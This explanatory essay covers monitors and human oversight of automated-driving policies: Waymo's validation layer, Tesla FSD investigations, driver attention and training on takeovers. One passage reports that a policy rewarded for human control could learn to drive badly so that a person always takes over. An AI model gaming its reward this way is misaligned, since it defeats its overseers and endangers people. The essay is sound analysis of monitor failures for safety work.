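Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes an onboard validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and Waymo calls it independent and "a separate, AI-based safety system". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into steering commands, did not meet Waymo's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since several competitors are building such systems.

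Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), makes it harder to tell what "independent" means. It describes a single foundation model that underlies the driving software, the simulator in which that software trains and the Critic that evaluates its driving. One part of this model, the World Decoder, generates the car's trajectories and also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, an object that the foundation model fails to represent could be missing from both the plan and the check. The layer may have other sources, such as direct laser measurements, but neither post says whether it does.

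NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack beside an end-to-end stack that uses the company's Alpamayo model. It calls the certified stack's perception classical, which suggests that it works quite differently from Alpamayo. Two systems built on different principles are less likely to make the same mistake about a scene. They can still fail together if they use the same cameras, and certifying one stack does not show that its errors are independent of the other's. The software debuts in a Mercedes-Benz that a driver supervises, so for now the driver is a further safeguard.

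These accounts leave out most of the information needed to test premise 4. Waymo's posts do not give the validation layer's miss rate, its false-alarm rate, how often it rejects a trajectory, or which sensors and training data it shares with the driving software. NVIDIA's product page does not explain how the car chooses between the two stacks when they disagree, or report how often both are wrong at once.

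Waymo might have enough experience to estimate such a miss rate. At an average of 20 miles an hour, its 200 million miles would take 10 million hours. If the policy had failed once in 10,000 hours, there would have been about 1,000 failures, and a layer that caught all of them would have a miss rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The actual calculation is harder because the software changed many times over those miles, and engineers would have to find the missed failures that didn't end in a crash.

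### Simple monitors and capable ones

A simple monitor is easier to keep independent of the policy. A program that brakes when a laser measures an obstacle inside the stopping distance shares no training data or annotators with the policy, and engineers can inspect all of it. But it does not account for the possibility that a child may follow a ball into the road. A monitor that does needs something like the policy's understanding of the scene, which developers usually get from similar data, similar networks or the same foundation model.

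*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that help evaluate such monitors. Safety gain is the improvement over the unmonitored system, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor's interventions. A miss rate alone doesn't measure how severe the missed dangers are or how often the car stops unnecessarily.

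Returning to the 1,000 failures in 10 million hours, suppose that a capable monitor has the 10% overlap with the policy from the opening example, and that a simple one misses 20% of failures regardless of their cause:

| Monitor | Failures missed (of 1,000) | Average time between unprotected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 200 | 50,000 hours |
| Capable | 101 | 99,000 hours |
| Both | 20 | 500,000 hours |

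The capable monitor is better than the simple one even though it shares more failures with the policy, so greater independence does not always make a monitor better. Using both works much better than using either alone, because the simple monitor catches most of the failures that the policy and the capable monitor share. This depends on the simple monitor's misses being unrelated to the causes of those shared failures. If heavy spray caused half of the 100 shared failures and also made the laser fail, the pair would miss those 50 and about 10 of the others, or one failure every 167,000 hours.

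Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one. Designers can limit these by having the simple monitor act only in narrow cases, such as braking when a collision is otherwise certain, and leaving earlier and gentler interventions to the more capable monitor. This works for physical dangers, which a basic sensor can often confirm at the last moment. A basic sensor can't detect a wrong diagnosis or a misread court judgment, so the independent check on a language model in healthcare or legal work is usually a person.

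## The driver as monitor and fallback

In most automated cars on sale, the independent check on the policy is also a person. The driver has to notice that the car is about to do something dangerous and then steer or brake, so one person serves as both monitor and fallback. Drivers share no cameras, software or training data with the policy, which helps satisfy premise 4, although fog or glare can hide the same obstacle from both. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to satisfy because a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may notice the danger late or be unable to respond.

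### Who watches and who acts

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide the work between car and driver as follows:

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot cope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver, with or without a warning | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
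| 3 | The car | The driver, when the car asks | Mercedes' Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The car | The car, by reaching a minimal risk condition | Waymo's driverless taxis |

Tesla classifies Full Self-Driving (FSD) as a Level 2 system, despite its name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sets out the driver's duties at this level in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The driver must supervise the system, intervene as necessary and obey traffic law, and remains fully responsible for the car at all times.

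According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Drive Pilot is the only Level 3 system available to US consumers, and only on certain roads in California and Nevada. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road, so the car has to detect when it is nearing its limits and request a takeover early. If the designers allow the driver ten seconds to respond, a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) travels 250 m in that time and has to drive itself safely throughout. If the car doesn't detect a problem, it makes no request, and the driver may not be watching the road.

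A Level 4 car needs no driver within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a particular city. The levels describe how the work is divided between car and driver, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 system may drive for months without a mistake, but its driver still has to watch the road.

### The four steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 25 m/s in fog, and a stationary car lies ahead in its lane. The driver has to complete four steps:

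1. Notice that there is something in the road.
2. Understand that it is a stationary car and that the automation is not braking for it.
3. Decide whether to brake or steer.
4. Act, by moving a foot to the pedal or turning the wheel.

If these steps take two seconds, the car travels 25 × 2 = 50 m before it begins to slow. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 52 m, so the driver needs 102 m to stop. If the fog hides the stationary car until it is 80 m away, the driver begins to brake with 30 m left and hits it at about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h. To stop in time, the driver would have to complete all four steps in 1.1 s.

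Two seconds is an assumption, and the real time depends on what the driver was doing. A driver already watching the obstacle has completed the first step before the danger becomes acute, but one reading a message has not started it.

The second step is harder for a supervisor than for an ordinary driver, who already knows whether they are braking. The supervisor has to work out whether the car is about to brake, and the car travels another 25 m during each second spent waiting to find out. Taking over earlier avoids this delay, but the supervisor then often interrupts a car that would have braked by itself.

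### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own experimental driving system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this system was in control, an operator sat in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and lit.

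The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would enter the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 s before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive.

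Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the system failed, and its system disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. The NTSB found that the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. Bus & Motorcoach News, a trade publication, quotes the investigators' finding that she had been looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone.

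If the operator had started a two-second takeover when the radar detected the pedestrian, she would have begun braking 3.6 s before the impact. That is an upper limit, since the radar may have detected the pedestrian before a person could have seen her. If the operator had instead responded to an alarm at the moment the system recognised the emergency, she would have begun braking 0.8 s after the impact. The operator could therefore be an effective fallback only if she was also watching the road.

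The software and the operator failed for unrelated reasons, so premise 4 was not the main problem. An operator who looks away for 30% of a trip will be looking away at the start of about 30% of sudden dangers, even if her lapses have nothing to do with the software's mistakes. Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The revision improves the policy, but safety in the next unfamiliar situation would still depend on the operator's attention.

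### When drivers switch the automation off

*Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 628 people who regularly used Level 2 systems. Of these, 76% agreed that they disengage the automation when they do not trust it, and 68% when driving is fun. Only 26% agreed that they do so when they notice they are bored. For sleepiness, 22% agreed and 62% disagreed.

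So the respondents intervened mostly because they doubted the car, and seldom because they doubted themselves. Leaving the automation on may be the better choice for a sleepy driver who is going to continue anyway, since switching it off does not make the driver any less sleepy. But that driver is a poor monitor and fallback, and the car's behaviour will not show this until the driver has to intervene.

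The answers date from the winter of 2020–21, and the researchers recruited partly at Tesla charging stations and in online owners' groups. Four in five respondents were men. The percentages may therefore not hold for today's drivers. They also measure what people remember or admit, which may differ from what they do.

Interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta support the same conclusion. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) used software to count pairs of keywords in the transcripts. It counted 138 pairs for disengaging because the driver expected the automation to fail, and 7 for fatigue or intoxication. The method is crude, and people may be reluctant to mention fatigue, but the gap is large. Many of these drivers took over before the car had done anything wrong, which makes takeovers harder to use as training data.

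### Why a more reliable system can have a worse supervisor

The Tempe operator was supervising an experimental system. It might seem that drivers would have an easier job with a better one, but there is an argument that they would do it less well:

1. A more reliable system gives its driver fewer mistakes to correct.
2. Drivers who see few mistakes come to trust the system.
3. Drivers who trust the system pay less attention to the road.
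4. Inattentive drivers take over late or not at all.

Therefore, as a system becomes more reliable, its driver catches a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

If a system makes one dangerous mistake in every 10 hours of use, someone who uses it for an hour a day gets practice handling one about every ten days. At one mistake in 10,000 hours, the average wait is 27 years.

Nordhoff and colleagues found that respondents who rated their cars highly at detecting lane markings and at accelerating and braking smoothly also trusted them more. Both measures came from the same questionnaire, so the correlation may only mean that trusting drivers gave their cars better ratings. They also cite several studies in which trust in driver assistance grew with use.

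The evidence for the third is mixed. In the survey's main statistical model, trust predicted how much drivers did other things at the wheel, with a standardised coefficient of 0.309, but the model explained only 9% of the variation. A larger model added the driver's age, personality and experience and the car's performance. Its table lists the effect of trust as both 0.309 and −0.044. Only the second value fits the 1.3% of variation the model explained, so the link may have disappeared. Most respondents also denied doing much else at the wheel, with an average answer of 2.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

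Better evidence comes from a study that Nordhoff cites, in which objective measurements and drivers' own reports both showed that drivers of Level 2 cars took on more side tasks over time. The same drivers reported that they focused more on the road when the automation was on. They may have been wrong, or the automation may have left them time for both.

A driver who is looking elsewhere must still complete all four steps of a takeover, which adds time. How much time varies with the distraction, and a designer would have to measure it for the system in question.

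Even if every step holds, a car can become safer while its driver becomes a worse supervisor. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours and its driver misses 2% of these mistakes, so harm occurs once every 50,000 hours. An update then makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver becomes less attentive. If the driver now misses 10% of mistakes, harm occurs once every 100,000 hours, half as often as before. If the driver misses 30%, harm occurs once every 33,000 hours or so, more often than before the update. The two effects cancel at a miss rate of 20%.

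By Tesla's own figures, its cars appear to be on the favourable side of this line. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Tesla reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged. That is 2.4 to 2.7 times the figure of about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The often quoted factor of seven compares FSD with an estimated average for all US cars. Critics reject that comparison because it mixes different crash definitions and kinds of driving.

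The smaller factor is also hard to interpret. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and Nordhoff's interviewees often switched automation off in bad weather and heavy traffic, which leaves more of the difficult miles in the manual total. The figures describe the driver and the software together, so they don't show what share of FSD's mistakes drivers catch or whether that share is falling.

### Cameras that watch the driver

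Manufacturers can answer the argument by monitoring the driver as well. Trust in the automation need not lead to a late takeover if a camera detects that the driver has stopped watching the road and the car gives a warning. Since 2024, Tesla has mainly monitored drivers with a cabin camera that tracks their face and eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Nordhoff's interviewees described the automation switching itself off when it detected too little attention.

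This helps most with the sleepy drivers in the survey, who would otherwise leave the automation on. But the camera is another monitor that can miss problems and raise false alarms. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the visual monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses who was apparently asleep at about 100 km/h in British Columbia. Other owners have reportedly fooled the camera with plastic dolls' heads.

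On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If such accounts are accurate, a driver can sleep without the system stopping the car in time. Nobody has reported how many sleeping drivers the driver-monitoring camera woke, so its miss rate can't be calculated from these cases.

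In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Its software update made alerts more prominent and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it.

A camera can measure where the driver's eyes point and whether they are open. It is less reliable at detecting when a driver looks straight at an obstacle but assumes that the car will brake. An alarm about inattention would not help that driver, who has noticed the obstacle but not understood the danger.

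If the car responds to a sleeping-driver alarm by switching off the automation, it hands control to someone who cannot use it. A safe design would have the car slow down and stop by itself, but that requires an automatic fallback, which Level 2 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether Full Self-Driving warns its drivers in time

Even an alert driver may need a warning when the car's cameras capture less than the driver can see. After moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, Tesla introduced software that checks whether glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images FSD uses. The software is an input monitor with the driver as its fallback.

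NHTSA has investigated the monitor since October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

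This fits the common-cause failure that premise 4 is meant to exclude. Glare on the camera can hide a vehicle from the policy, and the monitor has to detect the glare from the same images. The driver might still have seen the vehicle but had no reason to think that the car had not detected it.

According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused the company to report too few crashes. The agency has opened an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, in which it plans to examine the alerts and six more incidents that may be related (NHTSA, 2026).

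In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes did not know that FSD's view had deteriorated or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asked Tesla to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen would miss a silent alert, although a quieter alert makes sense if most alerts are false and drivers have begun to ignore them.

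The agency asks about the timing of a takeover, including how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. It also requests Tesla's studies of driver reaction times. Together, the answers and studies would show whether a typical driver has enough time to take over, which the crash reports alone cannot show.

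A reply to the letter was due by 12 August. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to mid-October 2026, lists neither a recall nor a closure of the analysis.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into cars that suddenly break traffic rules. The agency had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved FSD driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In some cases the car stopped correctly at the light, then moved off while it was still red.

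Even an attentive driver may not be able to intervene in time. A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² travels 4 m in two seconds, which can take it past the stop line before the driver has responded. The agency is therefore examining whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come without warning. If they do, the car would have to warn the driver earlier, or a machine monitor would have to block the manoeuvre. A better cabin camera would not solve the problem, because the driver was already watching.

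### A car without a steering wheel

Tesla's Cybercab has no driver to warn. The company began public rides in the two-seat taxi in parts of Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reports that the car has no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or mirrors, and Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026) adds that it has no brake pedal. Its software uses Tesla's full self-driving technology and relies only on cameras, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*.

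This design removes the lapses of attention described above, along with every correction an attentive driver would make. If drivers prevent the harm from nine in ten of a system's dangerous mistakes, the same software on the same roads would cause harm ten times as often without them, unless something else caught the mistakes. Tesla's collision figures for supervised driving cannot simply be applied to the Cybercab, because they include the effect of drivers' corrections. Limiting the service to parts of one city may reduce the number of difficult situations, but the figures do not show by how much.

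When a supervised Tesla detects glare or fog, it can alert the driver, but a Cybercab has to slow down, stop or continue safely by itself. If the Cybercab does not detect the problem, nobody inside can brake. NHTSA's visibility investigation covers the supervised system, so it does not establish whether the Cybercab has the same weakness.

NHTSA has opened a separate audit of an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs. US rules still require controls such as a foot brake, although the agency proposed in June 2026 to drop that requirement for automated vehicles. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained an exemption for its cars that lack driver's controls, while Tesla certified the Cybercab itself. NHTSA has asked whether a person can drive the car, whether the touchscreen can move it, and whether Tesla relied on temporary controls to certify it.

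These questions concern compliance with rules written for human drivers. A foot brake would not make the car safer if the passenger was asleep or could not drive. Evidence that the automatic fallback works would have to come from how the car behaves when its policy fails, not from a valid certificate.

Fred Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The agency has not found that they do. A driver could slow a supervised Tesla that was speeding, but a Cybercab has no brake pedal for a passenger to use.

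## What drivers' takeovers can and cannot teach a driving policy

When a driver takes over from an automated car, the car can store a record that developers later use to retrain its policy. The cars in the study by Ren and colleagues save the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, including the sensor data, the policy's plans and the driver's response. Each record shows that a person disagreed with the policy, but this is only a rough sign of danger, because drivers sometimes take over late, take over for reasons unrelated to safety, or miss the danger.

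### Why developers want takeover data

Careful drivers' demonstrations contain few of the states a policy has to recover from. A small steering error can therefore take the car into a state that was rare in training, where another error is more likely.

Suppose a drive has 1,000 steps and the policy has a 0.01% chance of making its first error at each step. About 10% of drives then contain an error, on average halfway through. If the policy cannot recover, about 500 bad steps follow, so the average over all drives is 50 bad steps. If the policy has learned to recover within 20 steps, the average falls to 2.

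DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published in 2011, supplies the missing examples in four steps:

1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat.

The third step is hard for a person, who has to choose a steering angle without controlling the car. During DAgger's training runs, control may also switch at random between the policy and the expert. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) consider this unrealistic with a real person. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person chooses when to take over, and the policy imitates what the person did while in control.

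Takeover data has an advantage over ordinary demonstrations because it comes from states that the policy itself reaches. It is also easy to collect, because a fleet with supervising drivers produces it every day.

### Scoring the actions that drivers reject

HG-DAgger learns from the driver's actions and ignores the policy's own. Peng and colleagues use both in a method called proxy value propagation. Suppose a driver takes over in state s, replacing the policy's action a_n with their own action a_h. A network Q, which assigns a value to each action, learns to minimise

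(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

It therefore learns a value near +1 for the driver's action and near −1 for the rejected one. The policy learns to choose actions with high values.

Most steps involve no takeover and have no label. For these, the network works backwards from the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ≈ γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here max means the value of the best action a′ in the next state, and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and the best next action has a value of 1, the current action gets 0.9 and the action before it gets 0.81, so a few takeovers affect the values of many other steps.

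Peng and colleagues tested the method with five students, who supervised simulated cars and took over when they saw fit. After 40,000 steps in the MetaDrive simulator, the policy reached its destination on 85.7% of drives on new roads. HG-DAgger succeeded on 4.5%, although it used more than twice as much human driving. Without the backward step, the new method succeeded on 22.0%. The researchers repeated the human experiments only a few times and reported the best version of each policy, so the exact differences are uncertain.

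A simpler approach gives the policy a reward of +1 for each step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, a policy trained this way learned nothing useful. Peng and colleagues explain that the policy can collect the most reward by driving so badly that the person always takes over.

Later work moved the method out of simulation. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot within 15 minutes each, using a version of the method that also imitates the person's actions. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to an unmanned ground vehicle and replaced each single value with a distribution, so the network also estimates how uncertain an outcome is.

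Both the imitation and the values depend on the assumptions that the supervisor's action is right and that any action the supervisor does not override is acceptable.

### Preferences between trajectories

A developer can also treat a takeover as a comparison in which the driver's path is better than the one the policy had planned. The preference formula from the first section then applies to paths instead of written answers.

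When a driver takes over, the car never completes the rejected plan, so nobody knows whether it would have ended badly. The driver's path may also contain a late response. People can avoid the first problem by ranking several complete paths after the event. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, show this kind of ranking for a model that simulates traffic. But such rankings take extra human work that takeovers don't require.

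Ren and colleagues use a weaker form of preference. They assume only that something was undesirable about the recorded driving in the six seconds before a takeover, without assuming that any particular alternative was better. A second network, the scorer, gives the recorded path a score s and the alternatives a kind of average score s̄. For these six seconds, training reduces the penalty

log(1 + e^(s − s̄))

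The penalty is about 2.13 if the recorded path scores 2 points above the alternatives, and about 0.13 if it scores 2 points below them. The scorer therefore learns to give lower scores to driving that led to a takeover. It learns what good paths look like from ordinary driving.

### An invented log of 1,000 dangerous moments

In this invented log, a policy gets into 1,000 dangerous moments over a million miles. Drivers take over in 700 of them, but 200 of those takeovers are late. Drivers also take over 1,400 times for other reasons.

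| Event | Number | How it looks in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, takeover in time | 500 | A mistake with a good correction |
| Danger, late takeover | 200 | A mistake with a good correction |
| Danger, no takeover | 300 | Good driving by the policy |
| No danger, takeover for another reason | 1,400 | A mistake with a good correction |

Only a third of the 2,100 takeovers in the log were responses to danger, and fewer than a quarter were timely responses to danger. HG-DAgger would imitate the driver in all 2,100 cases, including the 200 late responses. Proxy value propagation would assign a value of −1 to the policy's actions in 1,400 harmless situations and no negative value to its actions in 300 dangerous ones.

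Takeovers are still worth reviewing to find danger. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a million miles contain 12 million ten-second stretches, and one in 12,000 of them includes a dangerous moment. A reviewer who watches a random takeover is therefore about 4,000 times as likely to find danger as one who watches a random stretch. But developers make a mistake when they treat the takeovers as correct labels and the rest of the log as safe.

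### Late takeovers

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 50 m from a stationary queue. If it brakes now, it needs to decelerate at 2.25 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who waits 1.5 s to see whether the car will brake by itself has 27.5 m left and must brake at 4.1 m/s².

The log then shows 1.5 s of steady driving towards the queue, followed by hard braking. Nothing went wrong, but a policy that imitates the whole recording learns to wait and then brake hard. On a wet road, the same delay could cause a collision.

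A developer could train only on the seconds after the takeover. This leaves out the policy's mistake, but the policy still learns how to respond when little room remains and has no example of braking earlier. The log does not show what the driver should have done before the takeover, so the developer has to work that out to supply an example.

### Takeovers for comfort, route or pleasure

In Nordhoff's interviews, Tesla users gave many reasons for taking over that have little to do with danger. Her software counted 28 mentions of passengers' discomfort, 17 of enjoying manual driving, 15 of a wrong route and 14 of practical limits such as being in a hurry. Another 35 mentions concerned new versions of the car's software, whose limits some drivers were testing. In eight mentions, drivers didn't know why they had taken over. These figures count mentions, not takeovers, so they cannot show what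 share of takeovers each reason accounts for.

In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, 35.8% of takeovers involved navigation problems, such as a missed right turn. Developers will want to correct missed turns, but these may not endanger anyone. If missed turns and near-collisions share the same label, the policy may improve mainly at following the route.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to separate real failures from what they call casual takeovers. They examined 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their software looks for other road users behaving in ways that the policy rarely met in training:

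1. A network trained on the policy's past experience predicts 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user a second ahead.
2. The software compares these predictions with what that road user did.
3. If the actual position had a probability below 0.01%, the software marks the state as unfamiliar.
4. It searches the recording up to the takeover for the first unfamiliar state and treats this as the start of the cause.

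If the software finds no unfamiliar state, it classes the takeover as casual and leaves it out of training.

This rule would discard many real failures. A policy can make a mistake while everyone else behaves normally, whether it plans a turn into the kerb on an ordinary street, as in the earlier example, or runs a red light. Zhou and colleagues limit their definition to failures that other road users cause because they consider these the most common, but a takeover outside that definition is not necessarily casual.

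Their test doesn't measure how often the software dismisses real failures. They took 2,400 moments of normal driving, treated each as a casual takeover, and found that the software classed 92.5% of them as casual. Software that classed every takeover as casual would have scored 100%. When they considered only road users within 20 m, the figure rose to 99.7%, but a car at 15 m/s covers 20 m in 1.3 s, so this limit could also make the software miss dangers that start further away. To measure how often it dismisses real failures, they would have to run it on takeovers that reviewers had already identified as necessary.

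The software also sets aside takeovers that it attributes to other parts of the car. In a simulated test, a planner standing in for the driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the perception system had missed. The software correctly found no fault in the driving policy in 94.7% of 600 frames. Excluding these takeovers is sensible when training the policy, but the danger was real, and a developer who deleted the records would lose evidence about the perception system.

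Suppose a filter removes 90% of the 1,400 harmless takeovers in the invented log, but also 40% of the 700 that mark danger. Of the 560 takeovers left, 75% mark danger, up from a third. But 580 of the 1,000 dangerous moments now have no takeover marking them, up from 300, so the policy learns about fewer dangers.

### Dangers that the driver did not see

A driver who has not noticed a cyclist will not take over to avoid them. If the policy passes too close and the cyclist keeps their balance, the log shows a smooth manoeuvre and no takeover. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the policy is doing what people want.

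They also state how much this matters. Let κ (kappa) be the rate of unwanted actions that the supervisor lets pass, ψ (psi) the rate of takeovers, and ε (epsilon) the share of the supervisor's own actions that are unwanted. During training, the expected total of unwanted actions, with later ones counting for less, is at most

(κ + ε·ψ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose κ is 0.3%, ψ is 2% and ε is 1%. The top line is then 0.3% + 0.02% = 0.32%, so missed dangers account for nearly all of it. As the policy improves, drivers take over less often, so ε·ψ shrinks. But κ may not shrink, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that people don't notice.

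κ was probably small in the experiments. Each session lasted at most an hour, the students rested for at least three hours afterwards, and they knew that their task was to watch. Someone who supervises the same commute every day has less reason to stay alert (see the previous section).

Drivers may also miss the same kinds of situations repeatedly. If they often overlook cyclists approaching from behind on the right, the log will contain hardly any takeovers for those cyclists, however many miles the fleet drives. Training on more of this data reinforces the policy's mistake. A monitor trained on the same takeovers would have the same gap.

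To find missed dangers, developers have to examine driving in which nobody took over. Reviewers who watched a random 1% of the invented log would spend more than 300 hours and could expect to find three of the 300 missed moments. Software that flags small gaps or hard braking would narrow the search, but it finds only the dangers its specification covers.

### Differences between drivers

Suppose that when the gap ahead falls to 1.5 s, half of all drivers brake at 3 m/s² and the other half keep their speed. A policy that minimises the squared error over both groups learns to brake at 1.5 m/s², which none of them chose. Ren and colleagues' model avoids this averaging by proposing 32 paths and, in training, adjusting only the one closest to the recorded example. It can therefore keep braking and continuing as separate options, but it still has to rank them, and the ranking will favour whichever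 option drivers chose more often in the log.

Nordhoff's interviews suggest how such differences arise. Drivers complained about some lane changes that were too aggressive and others that were too cautious. They also took over to avoid annoying other road users or embarrassing themselves, so the same person may respond differently with a passenger in the car or with someone close behind.

A fleet's log may also mix takeovers by people with different jobs. Ren and colleagues used cars supervised by both ordinary drivers and professional safety testers, and did not report separate results for the two groups. A tester may take over at the first doubt, or deliberately wait to see what the car will do. A developer who knows who was driving can compare each takeover with that person's usual behaviour. A takeover by someone who rarely intervenes is stronger evidence than one by someone who intervenes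 every few minutes.

### Which earlier decision was wrong

Suppose a car pulls out to pass a bus while another car is approaching in the distance. Eight seconds later the oncoming car is close, and the driver takes over, brakes hard and steers back into the lane. The log records when the driver took over, but the mistake was pulling out eight seconds earlier, which left the driver with only poor options.

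Proxy value propagation can even reward such a mistake. The driver's rescue has a value near 1, and the backward formula uses the best action available in the next state, so the action that led to the rescue gets a value near γ, or 0.9 in the example above. The network learns that the position is good if someone then makes the right emergency manoeuvre. The method's strong results show that the backward step helps on average, but not that it identifies early mistakes.

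Zhou and colleagues tested how much the choice of moment matters. They recreated cases in simulation in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, or a vehicle cut in after overtaking. They used less than 5% of the cases for training and compared three methods:

| Training method | Crossing cases passed | Crossing cases with a collision | Cut-in cases passed | Cut-in cases with a collision |
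|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the recorded case | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Start the cause at a random moment | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
| Start the cause at the first unfamiliar state | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

In the last two methods, other road users can respond to the car for part of the simulation instead of always following the recording. The policy hardly improved when training began at the takeover, but starting at the earliest moment wasn't best either.

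In cases that the policy neither passed nor ended with a collision, the car got stuck. With a random starting moment, the car got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases, so much of the fall in collisions came from the car not moving. With the first unfamiliar state, it still got stuck in 18%. The results support looking for an earlier cause, at least when another road user does something unusual. In the bus example, no other road user does, so the method would find no cause.

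### What 11,162 takeovers taught a driving model

Ren and colleagues tested several remedies together on real takeovers. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they assembled up to 134 possible paths. These included the recorded path, the model's own 32 plans, three random variations of each plan, and five copies of the driver's correction, starting 0.5 to 2.5 s earlier.

Starting a correction earlier can produce a path that doesn't fit the car's motion or stay on the drivable area. When the car's speed or direction differed too much from the shifted path's initial speed or direction, the researchers used a random variation of the recorded path instead. Some shifted paths in their examples still ran off the drivable area. The model's own plans supply alternatives in such cases and when the takeover was unnecessary.

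The scorer then ranked all the paths. If the best one beat the recorded path by more than 0.1 points, it became the new training example. This happened for about 34% of the examples in the six seconds before takeovers. Everything else in the log stayed the same. The researchers then retrained the parts of the model that propose paths and choose between them.

They tested the results on 587 difficult scenes, which they reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of successful scenes:

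| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Refined examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Oncoming vehicle to meet and pass | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Obstacle to bypass, with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
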